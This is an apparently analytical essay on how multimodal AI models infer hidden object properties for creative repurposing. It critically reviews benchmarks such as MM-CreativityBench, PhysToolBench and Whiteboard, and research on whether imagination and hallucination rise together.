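Unlike a crack or a bulge, an object's weight usually isn't visible, although models can estimate it. According to *Aligning Perception, Reasoning, Modeling and Interaction* (2025), a survey of AI for the physical world, they typically combine the object's apparent size with the usual weight of such objects and with learned links between appearance and weight. These estimates tend to be more reliable in restricted settings than in open-ended ones, according to the survey. A living-room shelf is an open-ended setting. A hollow resin bookend with bronze-coloured paint has the size, category and appearance of a heavy object, so all three clues would lead a model to overestimate its weight.

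Motion can provide information that a still picture lacks. *SiPhy* (2026), which presents a method for estimating physical properties from a single image, describes other methods that infer mass and friction from video because these properties are closely tied to how things move. A clip of someone pushing the bookend across a table would be better evidence of its weight than another photograph from the same angle.

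*Physical AI* (2026), another survey, gives the example of a cup whose ceramic look suggests it is fragile. It recommends treating such predictions as hypotheses, not measurements. The same caution applies to the made-up proposals below. Each could be sensible or useless, depending on something the camera didn't record.

| Property | Proposed use | What the photograph leaves open | What the user could do |
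|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | Hold a door open with a bronze-coloured bookend | It may be hollow or made of resin | Lift it |
| Hollowness | Run a cable through a curtain rod | The rod may be solid or have a blockage inside | Take off an end cap and look through |
| Heat resistance | Pour boiling water into a glass jar | Ordinary glass may crack from sudden heat | Use a metal pan unless the jar's label says it is heatproof |
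| Brittleness | Tap in a tack with a ceramic mug | The mug may have a fine crack, and even a sound one may chip | Use a block of wood |
| Look-alike material | Stop a chopping board from sliding with a black mat | The mat may be hard plastic with a rubbery texture | Press it with a fingernail and push it along the worktop |

The pen grip in the wrapping-paper task is a real example of a look-alike material. The benchmark labels it a rubber grip sleeve, but its description lists a foam core with a polyurethane skin. The difference hardly matters for holding paper, since the surface is grippy either way, but it could matter if the sleeve were used near heat or a solvent. Models may have trouble with such cases even without a misleading name. The small models in *When Visual Signals Mislead* often accepted "rubber" as the material when it was wrong.

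### What the benchmark supplied in words

Qian and colleagues ran into this problem when they built their multimodal benchmark. They knew what every part was supposed to be like because an image generator had produced the pictures from lists of attributes, but the pictures didn't always make it clear. So they had GPT-5.4 judge whether the pictures alone provided enough evidence for each attribute. When the pictures didn't, they added a short description of the missing attribute, such as the part's material, rigidity, hollowness or accessibility.

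The descriptions covered all the candidate parts without revealing which one was correct or how to use it. The models were also told to trust the text about whether a part was free or blocked, even if the picture seemed to show otherwise. In the overflow task, for example, the text said the razor blade was "blocked", so the models were supposed to treat it as blocked even if it looked easy to reach.

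This is a sensible way to keep the tasks fair, since a model shouldn't fail because an image generator drew rubber that looks like plastic. But it means the benchmark mostly tests whether models use the facts they receive, and is a weaker test of whether they detect missing ones. The models could inspect objects and parts or give a final answer, but they couldn't ask the user a question or see the result of a physical test. A model that identified the comb's springiness as unknown could only mention the uncertainty in its answer.

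Someone who sends a photograph of their bathroom doesn't describe every part of it, so the model has to keep track of which properties are visible and which it is filling in from general knowledge.

### When is it sound to fill in the gaps?

A model has to fill in some attributes from general knowledge, or it couldn't even conclude that a metal key is rigid. Under the standard proposed earlier, an inferred attribute should hold for nearly all similar objects, and nothing in the picture should count against it. A model can therefore infer that a ceramic plate will probably break if it falls on a tiled floor, but not that the plate is safe to put in a hot oven, because many plates aren't.

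It also matters whether the claim is a comparison. One task that Zhang and colleagues drafted for their benchmark is about holding boiling water. The expected answer is a glass cup, and the three alternatives (a throwaway cup, a box and a bottle) are all plastic. This is reasonable because glass generally withstands heat better than thin plastic. But being the best of the four doesn't make the cup safe. The claim "this glass can take boiling water" goes beyond the comparison, and the photograph may not support it.

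Lin, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate*, suggested being more generous towards inferences about things that aren't visible. They used POPE, a test that asks yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a spoon in the image?", and noticed that some answers it would count as hallucinations had a sensible basis. In one picture, a girl is holding the controller of a Wii, a games console played on a television. No television is visible, but there is very likely one in front of her. In another, a set of tableware suggests that there is a spoon.

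Lin and colleagues argue that a model that infers the television or the spoon is being creative. They collected such cases into a new test, POPE-C, and measured how often models inferred the unseen object. Gemini Pro Vision did so 46.15 per cent of the time when it answered directly and 69.23 per cent when several copies debated the answer. For GPT-4o, the figure rose from 23.08 to 38.61 per cent.

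The criticism of the scoring has merit, because a yes-or-no test can't distinguish a guess based on a visible clue from a guess based on nothing, and the first is better. From the controller, for example, it would be sound to infer that there is probably a television in the room.

The question, however, was whether there was a television in the image. The model's "yes" is false if the reference world is the picture, even though a similar claim about the room would probably be true. That answer would mislead a person who wanted to know what was in the photograph. One remedy is to let the model answer that no television is visible but there is probably one nearby.

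It is also doubtful that the inference is creative. Under the standard definition, a creative idea must be both original and useful, and a television is the first thing most people would associate with a games console. POPE-C therefore rewards the model for a familiar connection rather than the unfamiliar kind that repurposing requires.

Because every case in POPE-C contains an object that the model is supposed to infer, a model that always answered "yes" would get a perfect score. The test also appears to have only 13 cases, since five of the six scores that Lin and colleagues report are exact multiples of one-thirteenth. If so, Gemini Pro Vision's improvement came from three more correct answers.

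Lin and colleagues also don't give a rule for deciding which inferences count as creative. Elsewhere in the same paper, they say that inferring a bed from a mattress, or a laptop from a keyboard, is an unreasonable guess. The keyboard example is easy to defend, because many keyboards belong to desktop computers. The mattress example is harder to distinguish from the tableware one. If anything, the mattress seems to support the stronger inference, since most mattresses are on beds, while plenty of table settings don't include a spoon.

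Someone who needs to stir a tin of paint can use a suggested spoon only if it exists. The suggestion "Use the spoon from the set on the table" fails if the set has only knives and forks. "If there is a spoon in that set, use its handle" is just as imaginative and doesn't depend on a guess about what the set contains.

In another of Lin and colleagues' examples, one copy of a model noticed a strap on a person's shoulder and suggested that it was attached to a bag. This led another copy to look at the picture again, and it found a handbag only partly visible at the bottom edge. The guess was useful because it pointed to a particular place to check.

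### How a model can deal with a missing property

When an idea depends on something that isn't clear from the picture, a model can look more closely, ask the user, suggest a quick physical test or state what it is assuming. The best choice depends on what information is missing and what would happen if the model were wrong.

Looking more closely at the picture requires nothing from the user, so it is a sensible first step. Zhang and colleagues tried this on their broken-tool tasks. A separate program located each object and cropped it from the picture, and the model examined these close-ups before answering. GPT-5's score rose from 36.75 to 54.81 per cent, and GPT-4o's from 35.54 to 45.78 per cent. Many of the original mistakes may therefore have involved details that were already in the picture.

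Some of the gain could have come from the model rejecting tools more readily, though, because "none of these" was always the right answer in this group. One much weaker model scored 56.02 per cent on it because it tended to reject every tool. A useful model has to recognise a sound plunger as well as a cracked one, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how the close-up method affected tasks in which the tools worked.

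Magnification cannot reveal what is inside a vacuum bag. In such cases the user often knows the answer, and the model needs to ask only one question, such as "Is the bag full?" The answer should affect the model's advice, so asking about the bag's colour or brand would waste the user's time.

A physical test is better when the user doesn't know either. Robotics researchers use touch as well as sight. *Robotic Perception with a Large Tactile-Vision-Language Model for Physical Property Inference* (2025) describes a system that predicts hardness and roughness from a touch sensor's images, and an experiment in which GPT-4V inferred how thick a liquid was from force readings. A person at home can get similar information by squeezing a pad, lifting a bookend or stirring a pot.

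The test has to be safer than the proposed use. Pouring boiling water into a jar to see whether it cracks could cause the accident the user is trying to avoid. If the user can't check safely, the model should recommend an object that doesn't raise the same doubt, such as a metal pan. With the hook, the user could press the rubber pad against a hidden patch of wall for a day to see whether it marks the paint.

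Stating an assumption is enough when a mistake would do little harm and be easy to notice. For example, a model can say "This should hold the door if the bookend is heavy" because the user can try it straight away, and the worst likely outcome is that the door closes. The same wording would be inadequate for the glass jar, because the user would discover the mistake only after pouring in the water.

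For the overflow slot, a model could tell the user to take the guard comb off the trimmer, check whether its teeth fit the opening, and work them gently through the hair. It could also warn the user to stop if the teeth start to bend, since a broken tooth might add to the blockage. It doesn't need to specify the type of plastic.

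## How well do models ground unusual uses in what they see?

The hook, wrapping-paper and overflow cases show how an answer can go wrong, but not how often. To measure the frequency, researchers need a large set of tasks, a fixed rule for which answers are right, and a record of what the model looked at before it answered.

### Choosing among a few objects

An older model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, already matched people on a simple version of the problem. Gjerde and colleagues asked 100 people to pick a stand-in for a missing tool from four objects, as in the hot cake question. The participants chose the suitable object about 86 per cent of the time. GPT-4o scored 85 per cent when instructed to assess each object separately first, but about 12 points below people when it could only name its choice. The earlier GPT-3.5 averaged about 39 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

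In a second experiment, adding five options lowered the scores of both people and models. Showing the options as pictures instead of words made little difference to people or GPT-4o, but it significantly reduced Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy.

A solver who is given a short list of objects can skip much of the work. Someone looking around a bathroom has to notice the candidates first, then work out which part of which object would help. The MacGyver problems, which Yufei Tian and colleagues published in 2024, are closer to this because each describes a predicament in words and asks for a plan. In one, debris lies at the bottom of a deep pool, and the solver has a short skimmer, a pool noodle broken in half, leaky goggles and long tongs.

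Plans like these are hard to score because several could work. Researchers who use MacGyver often have another language model judge them. Qian and colleagues say this makes creativity hard to measure rigorously, and they designed their own tests so that each task has a known object and part as its answer.

### How MM-CreativityBench works

Qian and colleagues call the image-based test MM-CreativityBench. They built each task starting from the answer. They chose an object, one of its parts and an affordance that the part's listed attributes support. For example, the rubber pad on a curtain rod can cushion a hard object. GPT-5.4 then wrote an everyday problem that requires the chosen affordance, without mentioning the object or the part. One such problem is the towel hook that dents the paint.

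Next, they added distractors. Some can do something similar to the gold answer but lack a decisive property or are in the wrong state. Others don't suit the task at all but would naturally be in the same room. Human annotators checked that the gold part would work, that each distractor failed for an identifiable reason and that pictures could show the part that mattered. They reworded or discarded tasks that fell short. The final test has 333 tasks, 974 objects and 6,344 parts.

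The image generator Gemini-3.1-Image-Pro produced pictures at three levels. The first shows the whole room with all the candidate objects. The second shows a single object on a white background, with each part's name printed beside it. The third is a close-up of one part.

With these pictures, as in the household cases, the model can only inspect an object, inspect a part, or answer. It must inspect an object to learn the names of its parts.

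The instructions require the model to compare several candidates instead of stopping at the first plausible one. One score is the share of cases in which the model named the right object, and a stricter score counts only those in which it also named the right part.

### Scores on the 333 tasks

Qian and colleagues tested eight models that had no special training. GPT-5.4 chose the right object in 43.5 per cent of tasks, and both the right object and the right part in 19.2 per cent. The best of the eight, Qwen3-VL-32B, chose both correctly in 24.0 per cent.

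The last column below is calculated from two published figures: how often a model named the right part and, when it did, how often it had inspected that part. All figures in the table are percentages of the 333 tasks.

| Model | Right object | Right object and part | Right part, after inspecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 44.7 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.5 | 19.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.1 | 19.2 | 18.3 |
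| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | 18.3 | 5.1 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 40.2 | 18.3 | 16.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 35.4 | 16.5 | 9.0 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 42.6 | 15.6 | 14.7 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 34.5 | 15.0 | 14.4 |

These scores are low but well above chance. The researchers trained a version of Qwen3-VL to search thoroughly, and it inspected an average of 6.6 different objects per task, so a typical scene has at least that many. With about 6.5 parts per object, a random guess would find the right part only 2 or 3 per cent of the time.

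The order of the models is less certain than it looks in the table. With 333 tasks and a success rate of about a fifth, a score could easily have been four percentage points higher or lower on a different set of similar tasks. Qian and colleagues advise against relying on small differences in rank and put more weight on the gap between the first two columns, which appears for every model. Even when GPT-5.4 identified the right object, it named the right part less than half the time.

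The paper is from May 2026 and includes no Claude or Gemini models, so its scores are a poor guide to what the strongest models could do by the end of that year.

### Right answers without a close look

GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL-8B each named the correct part in 64 tasks. GPT-5.4 had looked at the close-up of that part in only 27 of them (42 per cent), while Qwen3-VL-8B had done so in 61. Whether a model inspected the part matters more for evidence-seeking creativity than its headline score does.

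GPT-5.4 may have based the other 37 answers on other pictures. The picture of the room may have shown the part, and if GPT-5.4 had inspected the whole object, it had seen a picture with the parts labelled. But only the close-up came with a description of the part's material and state, so GPT-5.4 gave these answers without the best available evidence that the part was usable.

Skipping inspections may also have lowered GPT-5.4's score. In about half of the tasks where it named the right object, it hadn't inspected that object, so it had never received the list of part names. The instructions asked for exact names, so if the scoring was strict, some of its answers may have failed because they used a different name for the right part.

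According to the published figures, models that inspected the gold part went on to choose it between 53 per cent (Qwen3-VL-8B) and 86 per cent (Gemma-4-31B) of the time. GPT-5.4 inspected the gold part in 43 tasks and chose it in 27 of them. In 253 of its 269 wrong answers, it had never looked at the close-up of the gold part.

Qian and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is in grounding and reasoning, rather than in how much they explore. In support of this, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL-8B scored the same, even though GPT-5.4 inspected fewer than two objects and two parts per task on average, while Qwen3-VL-8B inspected about five objects and nearly four parts.

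The high success rates after inspection suggest that many errors happen earlier, when the model selects which parts to inspect. This isn't certain, because a model may inspect a part only after it has more or less chosen it, in which case the inspection would confirm the choice but not cause it. A better test would give the model the details of every part and record which one it chose.

### The same kind of task in words

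The text-only *CreativityBench* comes close to that test. Its main version gives the model a written description of every object and part at the start, so the model doesn't have to search. Qian and colleagues ran ten models on about 14,000 of these tasks. On average, the models chose the right object 51.5 per cent of the time, and both the right object and the right part 19.1 per cent of the time. Qwen3-32B got both right most often, at 25.9 per cent.

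The models were given all the descriptions, so a failure to look can't explain these results. Choosing between described parts is evidently hard in itself, which supports the researchers' conclusion about the image version.

The task is even harder when models have to search. In the interactive version, which Qian and colleagues ran on a tenth of the tasks, GPT-5.2's score fell from 14.2 to 8.3 per cent, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 24.9 to 7.0 per cent. Both models usually answered after two or three turns, so poor exploration is also a problem, even without pictures.

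Naming the right part doesn't guarantee good advice either. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, rated the instructions that accompanied correct choices on a scale from 1 to 5. The instructions averaged 3.59 for feasibility but 3.20 for physical grounding, which measured how well they relied on the part's actual attributes. The lowest average, 2.80, was for covering the conditions the target object must meet. For the taped box, the instructions would need to address whether the tape is thin enough for a key to tear.

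The models that most often chose the correct part did not give the best explanations. Qwen3-32B chose correctly more often than GPT-5.2, but when the models were right, GPT-5.2's explanations scored 3.87 for physical grounding, compared with 2.97 for Qwen3-32B's.

### Where the two benchmarks disagree

When the distractors had affordances similar to the gold answer's, models did worse in the image version but better in the text version. Qian and colleagues suggest that in the text version the similar objects act as a hint. If several things in the room are soft, for example, the model may infer that the task requires something to cushion an impact.

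In the image version, similar distractors often lowered the scores. The models had to tell close candidates apart by details such as shape and material, but they inspected similar candidates no more than dissimilar ones. Both explanations could be right, because a hint about the kind of property needed is useful when the descriptions are already available, but less useful when the model still has to find the details that separate similar objects, such as two soft ones.

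Results on familiar uses also differ between the benchmarks. On the five-level scale where the broken lens is rated 2, models working from text did better on the more familiar uses, at levels 3 to 5, than on those at levels 1 and 2. Models working from images took more turns on familiar uses but did no better on them. Qian and colleagues suggest that when a use is more natural, more of the other objects in the room could plausibly serve it too.

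The text results are based on 14,000 tasks, compared with 333 for the image results. If the image tasks were split evenly across five levels, each level would have about 67 tasks, and a score of 20 per cent would have a margin of error of about ten points either way. For the text tasks, split the same way, the margin would be about one and a half points. Chance could therefore partly explain why familiarity showed no benefit in the image version.

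### How much do the pictures contribute?

Qian and colleagues also ran MM-CreativityBench without pictures. The models generally scored lowest this way, although the gap varied between models. The pictures therefore helped, but the comparison doesn't show what the models learned from them.

*GroundBench* (Sattigeri, 2026) examined this more directly with a simpler task, in which models had to say what action a part of an object calls for, such as pushing a button or pulling a door. These uses are ordinary rather than creative, but a model still has to connect a part with an action. In an earlier companion evaluation, naming the part in the question greatly improved the answers of eight models. Sattigeri wanted to know whether the name helped models use the picture or simply revealed the answer.

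In one of several test conditions, three OpenAI models received pictures of 19 objects and a question that gave the location of the part but not its name. GPT-5 chose the right action for 10 objects, while GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini each chose correctly for 5. Always giving the most common action would also have scored 10. The models repeated the location almost perfectly in their answers, so they had processed it, but none of them beat that baseline. For 12 of the objects, however, the marked location was only approximate.

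In another condition, the question gave the part's name but not its location, and the models got 13 or 14 right. The name alone determined the action for every object in this set, so a model could succeed without using the picture.

Sattigeri then removed the pictures. When GPT-5 was given the part's name, its score rose from 13 to 17, which suggests that it had relied mainly on the text. But when GPT-4o mini was given both the name and the location, its score fell from 16 to 9. Each model answered each question only once, so some of these changes could be random, and 19 objects are too few for a firm conclusion about any model.

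More information didn't always help. Sattigeri added facts about how the part moves, such as the type of joint and its axis, to questions that already gave the name and location. This lowered the score in five of six tests and left it unchanged in the other. The tests covered GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini, each on two sets of objects.

Another test kept the picture the same but asked about a different part of the object, which required a different action. GPT-5 gave the new part's action in 86 per cent of 74 cases and the original part's action in 7 per cent. So it was responding to the part in the question, although it might have used only the part's name and not the picture. It failed all nine cases in which the action changed from pushing to lifting.

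Names could provide a similar shortcut in MM-CreativityBench. The gold part in the hook task is called "non-slip end pads", which suggests soft, grippy material even without an image. The pen's "rubber grip sleeve" and the storage bin's "base stiffener panel" are just as informative. Replacing these names with neutral ones, such as "part 3", would show how much the models rely on them. A name is unlikely to reveal whether a part is worn, wet or blocked, and an unusual use can depend on that.

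### What kinds of errors do models make?

Qian and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to sort the failures by cause. Three of the possible causes were physical: hallucinated affordances (A1), mismatches between a part's real properties and the job (A2), and parts that fall short in practice (A3). Category B covers impractical solutions, and category C covers solutions that are unsafe or violate the user's conditions.

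The untrained Qwen3-VL-8B had a physical error rate of 45.3%, of which mismatches accounted for 31.2 percentage points. A1 and A3 together made up the other 14.1 points, so mismatches were at least twice as common as hallucinated affordances. The true rate of hallucinated affordances could be somewhat higher, because GPT-5.4 apparently checked for invented features without a picture of the chosen object.

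The paper doesn't say what these are percentages of, but they seem to be percentages of all 333 tasks, not just the failures. After training, the same model gave 202 wrong answers, and the paper reports its physical errors as 25.8 per cent. No whole number of errors out of 202 rounds to 25.8 per cent, but 86 out of 333 does.

On that reading, many errors have no stated cause. The trained model gave 202 wrong answers, of which 86 were physical errors and none fell into the other published categories, leaving 116 unexplained. The untrained model gave 269 wrong answers, of which 151 were physical errors. The paper describes practical and safety errors as rare, so most of the remaining 118 are probably unexplained too.

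A likely explanation is that the missing errors may include many workable answers. The text-only benchmark has a fourth category, D, for answers that would work but are about as good as the gold answer or worse. The image paper doesn't list this category, but its instructions tell GPT-5.4 to "prefer" categories A, B and C when there is a concrete problem, which suggests there was another option. This remains a conjecture, because some of the missing errors could also be runs that ended without a usable answer.

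### Is there really only one right answer?

An everyday problem often has several good solutions, but both benchmarks accept only one. In the hook task, a folded towel would probably give the paint some protection, but it counts as completely wrong. In the wrapping-paper task, the storage bin has a stiffening panel in its base that might work as well as the lid as a flat surface, if the user could remove it. A model that suggested the panel would get credit for the object but not for the part.

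Qian and colleagues reply that the gold answer is a verified solution, but not necessarily the only one. They chose a single target so that they could compare models consistently, and they tried to remove any distractor that would work equally well. This is a good defence of using the benchmark to compare models. It is less convincing for the absolute scores, because GPT-5.4's advice might have worked more often than the 19.2 per cent of the time it matched the answer key.

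For the text-only results, Qian and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite compare the models' wrong answers with the gold ones, and it preferred the gold answer more than 95 per cent of the time. But they first gave it an explanation of why the gold answer was better, and even the lowest rating it could give described the model's answer as "somewhat reasonable". Its preference therefore doesn't show that the models' answers would have failed.

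The same judge rated how feasible each proposed action was, without comparing it with the gold answer. When GPT-5.2 chose the wrong object, its instructions averaged 4.30 out of 5, almost the same as the 4.39 when it chose correctly. GPT-5 Mini's instructions scored higher with the wrong object (4.46) than with the right object and part (4.26). Qwen3-32B's average fell from 3.23 to 2.69 when it chose the wrong object.

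The strict score may therefore miss more good ideas from the GPT models than from Qwen3-32B, which ranked first. However, the judge that produced these ratings received only text and may have rated fluent instructions too highly.

GPT-5.2's own results are another reason to doubt that the gold answers are always clearly best. It wrote the object descriptions and generated the tasks, but when it later attempted them, it chose the gold part only 18.2 per cent of the time.

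People often disagreed with the answer key too. Qian and colleagues gave 100 of the text tasks to ten people with backgrounds in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. They chose the right object 45.0 per cent of the time and the right part as well 14.6 per cent of the time, which is below the average for the models. After seeing the key's answers and the reasons for them, the participants gave them an average rating of 3.58 out of 5 for persuasiveness.

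Qian and colleagues attribute the low human scores to the effort of keeping track of many written descriptions. This is plausible, since people normally look at and handle objects instead of reading lists of their properties. But it also means a low score on this test isn't evidence of a weakness specific to AI. A human score on the image version would be more informative, but the paper doesn't report one.

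### Model-written facts and generated rooms

The answer key also depends on attributes that GPT-5.2 wrote. Human reviewers approved most of the entries they sampled, but each task relies on many entries, because the attributes of both the gold part and the distractors have to be right. If 5 per cent of the part descriptions were wrong, a scene with 40 parts would contain about two errors. Most would be harmless, but an error in the description of a distractor that is nearly as good as the gold part could make the wrong answer look best. The human annotators who checked the image tasks should have caught some of these cases.

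Qian and colleagues argue that generated pictures let them control what the model can see. In real photographs, poor lighting or an awkward angle can hide the important part of an object, which makes it hard to tell whether a model failed to see the part or failed to understand its use. They present the benchmark as an intermediate step and don't claim it replaces tests in real environments.

The control also makes the task easier than it would be in a real home. The generated rooms contain few unnecessary objects, and every part has a name and its own close-up. A person's photograph of a crowded bathroom shelf has none of these aids. A model that does well on MM-CreativityBench could still miss the curtain rod, or its rubber pads, in a real photograph.

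The broken-tool tasks in PhysToolBench, such as the one with the cracked plunger, raise fewer doubts about the answer key because the scorer doesn't have to choose between several workable ideas. They involve normal rather than creative uses of tools. But because the best human participant got nearly all of them right, GPT-5's low score on them is stronger evidence of a real weakness in judging objects from pictures.

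## Do imagination and hallucination rise together?

The benchmark results so far show how often models find a good unusual use, but not whether the models with the most unusual ideas also make the most things up. If imagination and hallucination rise together, training a model to stop inventing folding blades that aren't there might also stop it from noticing that a key's teeth can cut tape.

### The case for a trade-off

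Some researchers think a more inventive model must be less reliable, because new ideas and errors both come from departing from what is most likely. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) calls creativity and factuality "fundamentally at odds". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sees the link more positively. According to a 2024 survey by Jiang and colleagues, he considers hallucination a large part of what makes these models creative.

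Jiang and colleagues also draw historical parallels with Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy, which scholars first dismissed as an error, and Alexander Fleming's accidental discovery of penicillin. Neither is a good example of hallucination, because an unpopular or unplanned idea can still have evidence behind it. Copernicus was explaining the observed motions of the planets. Fleming noticed a mould's effect on bacteria, which is closer to evidence-seeking creativity.

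The main technical argument concerns temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely next word. If z_i is the model's score for word i and T is the temperature, the chance of picking that word is:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose a model is describing a key and, at a temperature of 1, has a 90 per cent chance of writing "teeth" next and a 10 per cent chance of writing "blade". Raising the temperature to 2 changes the chances to 75 and 25 per cent. The text gets more varied, but the setting applies to every word, so unlikely factual claims become more common along with unlikely ideas. A good repurposing idea combines an unusual use with an accurate description of the object, and we can't raise the temperature for the use alone. Other ways of making a model more inventive may not have this drawback.

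*Shakespearean Sparks* (He, Zhang and Cheng, 2025) measured the effect by asking four Llama models factual questions with at least three accepted answers, 50 times per question. It counted wrong answers as hallucination and the number of different correct answers as creativity. In the model tested at several temperatures, both rose as the temperature went from 0.6 to 1.0. The larger models also tended to score higher on both, but the four came from different generations, so size wasn't the only difference between them. Counting correct answers is also a weak measure of creativity, since someone who knows three correct answers can list them without having a new idea.

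Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, defended hallucination on other grounds. People often fill gaps in their knowledge with a plausible story, which helps them make sense of events and communicate. If models do something similar, removing the habit could remove a useful ability. Sui and colleagues used a classifier to rate how story-like each reply was in three collections of dialogue. The false replies scored higher on average than the others in all three. The averages were 0.620 and 0.518 in the collection with the widest gap, and 0.655 and 0.638 in the one with the narrowest.

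However, the replies with the widest gap came from people, not models. Story-like replies were also more coherent, but the statistical model linking the two explained almost none of the variation. Sui and colleagues didn't measure creativity, and they call for experiments on whether readers benefit. Their results therefore only weakly support a trade-off, though later papers often cite them as evidence for one.

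### Scoring both on the same response

Researchers usually measured creativity on one set of responses and hallucination on another, so they couldn't tell whether the two occurred together. In *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called Whiteboard that scores both on the same response. They gave the same 80 text prompts to 79 language models from 18 providers, with reasoning modes switched off, and collected one response per prompt from each model. Of these, 6,229 could be scored.

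The prompts cover eight kinds of task, including stories, analogies and computer code. One asks for eight unusual uses of an ordinary object. It resembles the Alternative Uses Test, except that it requires the uses to be physically possible and rules out invented capabilities. For a key, it would allow tearing tape with its teeth but not cutting tape with a folding blade. The model gets only the object's name, so it can use general facts about keys but can't examine a particular one.

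A program computes the scores from many small measurements, such as how rare an idea is compared with a bank of common answers and whether the object's properties support it. No language model acts as judge. For the main scores, the program multiplies a response's imagination score by a support check, *g*, which runs from 0 to 1:

checked imagination = raw imagination × g

The value of *g* depends on how well the response stays within what the prompt allows. Like Kim and Runco's formula, this gives no credit to an original idea that is unsupported. A separate hallucination score covers anything the response adds that the prompt doesn't allow.

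Two of the stories that Tang and colleagues audited by hand show the difference. Each prompt listed facts that the story had to respect. In the first story, visitors must find their way out under flickering lights with a broken compass. The listed facts include a marble floor with raised cracks and a character, Priya, who remembers left and right by touch. The model had Priya feel the cracks and use them as a map to the exit. This is an unusual use for a floor, and it uses only properties given in the prompt.

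In the second story, Otto can identify coins by their weight and has to return a lost pouch in thick fog. The model had him recognise the coins as the ones used at one spice stall, whose keeper then confirmed that the pouch belonged to a regular customer. But Otto can tell only the type of coin from its weight, and none of the listed facts implied that the stallkeeper knew the owner. The program flagged both claims as unsupported, and without them Otto can't return the pouch.

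According to Tang and colleagues, both responses in each audited pair reached the top of the imagination scale. At least in these cases, fabrication didn't lower the imagination score, and only the hallucination score distinguished the two responses.

### Negative correlations almost everywhere

Tang and colleagues compared seven kinds of imagination with nine kinds of hallucination, using the raw scores, the scores with the support check, and a third version that also subtracts part of the opposite score. That makes 189 correlations across the 79 models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on both measures, and −1 that they ranked in exactly the reverse order.

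Only 23 of the correlations passed the statistical tests, and 22 of those were negative. For example, the correlation between imaginative storytelling and unsupported detail was −0.66 with the support check applied. The one positive correlation, between analogies and unsupported detail, was 0.27 and only just passed.

The pattern also held for individual prompts. Of the 80 prompts, 55 had scores that varied enough for this analysis. All 55 correlations were negative, with a median of −0.63, and 54 were statistically significant.

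Tang and colleagues asked whether some kinds of hallucination are useful, as the defenders of confabulation suggest. Two people rated 6,640 responses without seeing the program's scores. They judged that the prompt permitted about a fifth of the unsupported content. The share stayed between 18.7 and 22.8 per cent for every kind of content, including invented detail and false claims carried over from an analogy.

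Tang and colleagues conclude that imagination is the "antidote" to hallucination. That is a claim about cause, and their evidence doesn't support it.

### How much of the result comes from the scoring?

The human ratings are the first reason for caution. When the two raters' scores replaced the program's, the correlation between imagination and unsupported content across models was only −0.14, compared with −0.41 for the program. Its 95 per cent interval ran from −0.37 to +0.11, so the raters' scores are compatible with no relationship. Tang and colleagues reply that one rating from 0 to 4 may be too coarse to detect what 16 detailed scores can. That is possible. The interval also leaves little room for a strong positive correlation, which we would expect if the trade-off view applied to differences between models.

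General ability could explain much of the rest. A more capable model may have better ideas and also make fewer mistakes, without either causing the other. When Tang and colleagues adjusted for a measure of capability, the overall correlation shrank from about −0.41 to −0.093. They point out that the measure is partly based on imagination scores, so the adjustment may remove some of the relationship they were trying to detect. The 22 negative correlations for specific pairs survived the adjustment, though many weakened, so general ability explains the overall correlation better than it explains those pairs.

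Differences in overall model quality could also explain why all 55 prompts agree. The same models answered every prompt, so if some are simply better, they will tend to do well on both scores each time. The 55 results are therefore far from being 55 independent confirmations.

The scoring itself may produce part of the negative correlation, which is a harder problem. If a model invents a blade for a key, the support check lowers its imagination score, and the invented blade also raises its hallucination score. Models that often do this will look both unimaginative and unreliable, whatever is happening inside them. Tang and colleagues come close to saying this when they describe the strongest pairs as "a single operation read from two sides". For instance, a good analogy requires knowing which facts don't carry over, and the matching hallucination is carrying over one of those facts.

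They tried to adjust for measurements that fed into both scores. For the main results, no single measurement did, so the adjustment removed nothing. It also couldn't detect two differently named measurements that respond to the same mistake. The raw scores are somewhat reassuring, because six of the 22 negative correlations appear there, before the program applies the separate support check. But the strongest correlation, −0.81 for analogies, comes from the version that subtracts part of one score from the other, and the same pair didn't pass the tests in the raw version.

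The 22 correlations represent only nine distinct pairs, which recur in different versions of the scores. These pairs involve stories, analogies, hypotheses, code and the consequences of impossible premises. Whiteboard found no reliable relationship in either direction for the two kinds of task closest to repurposing, which are proposing unusual uses and solving a practical problem with a fixed set of tools.

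Differences between prompts accounted for 74.5 per cent of the variation in imagination scores and differences between models for only 0.41 per cent, so the correlations compare models whose imagination scores were hard to tell apart. In an earlier version of the study, most of the main correlations disappeared when Tang and colleagues changed the tool that compares meanings or the bank of common answers.

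Whiteboard is still useful evidence against the strong trade-off view. If more imaginative models had to be much less reliable, some sign of it should have appeared among 79 of them. The program already records how rare each idea is, so without collecting new responses, researchers could check whether rarity alone correlates with the number of invented capabilities in the unusual-uses task. A positive correlation would suggest that the scoring had hidden a trade-off.

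### Does reducing hallucination make models less creative?

Several experiments have measured a model's creativity before and after applying a method meant to reduce hallucination. They test the effect of changing a model, which comparing different models can't show.

Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, tested three such methods on open models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. The tasks were programming problems that ban the usual techniques and stories that must meet up to 39 requirements. Banerjee and colleagues expected all three methods to reduce creativity, but the results differed:

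- **Chain of Verification** has the model draft an answer, write questions that would check it, answer them and revise. Variety and novelty rose for most models, by about 2 to 8 per cent in typical cases and by up to 12.5 per cent for the smallest model on the programming problems.
- **Decoding by Contrasting Layers** favours words that become more likely between the model's earlier and later stages of processing. Novelty usually fell by 1 to 3 per cent, and by about 8 per cent for the smallest model's stories.
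- **Retrieval-augmented generation** gives the model relevant documents to work from. It made little difference, possibly because the documents were programming tutorials that didn't fit the problems.

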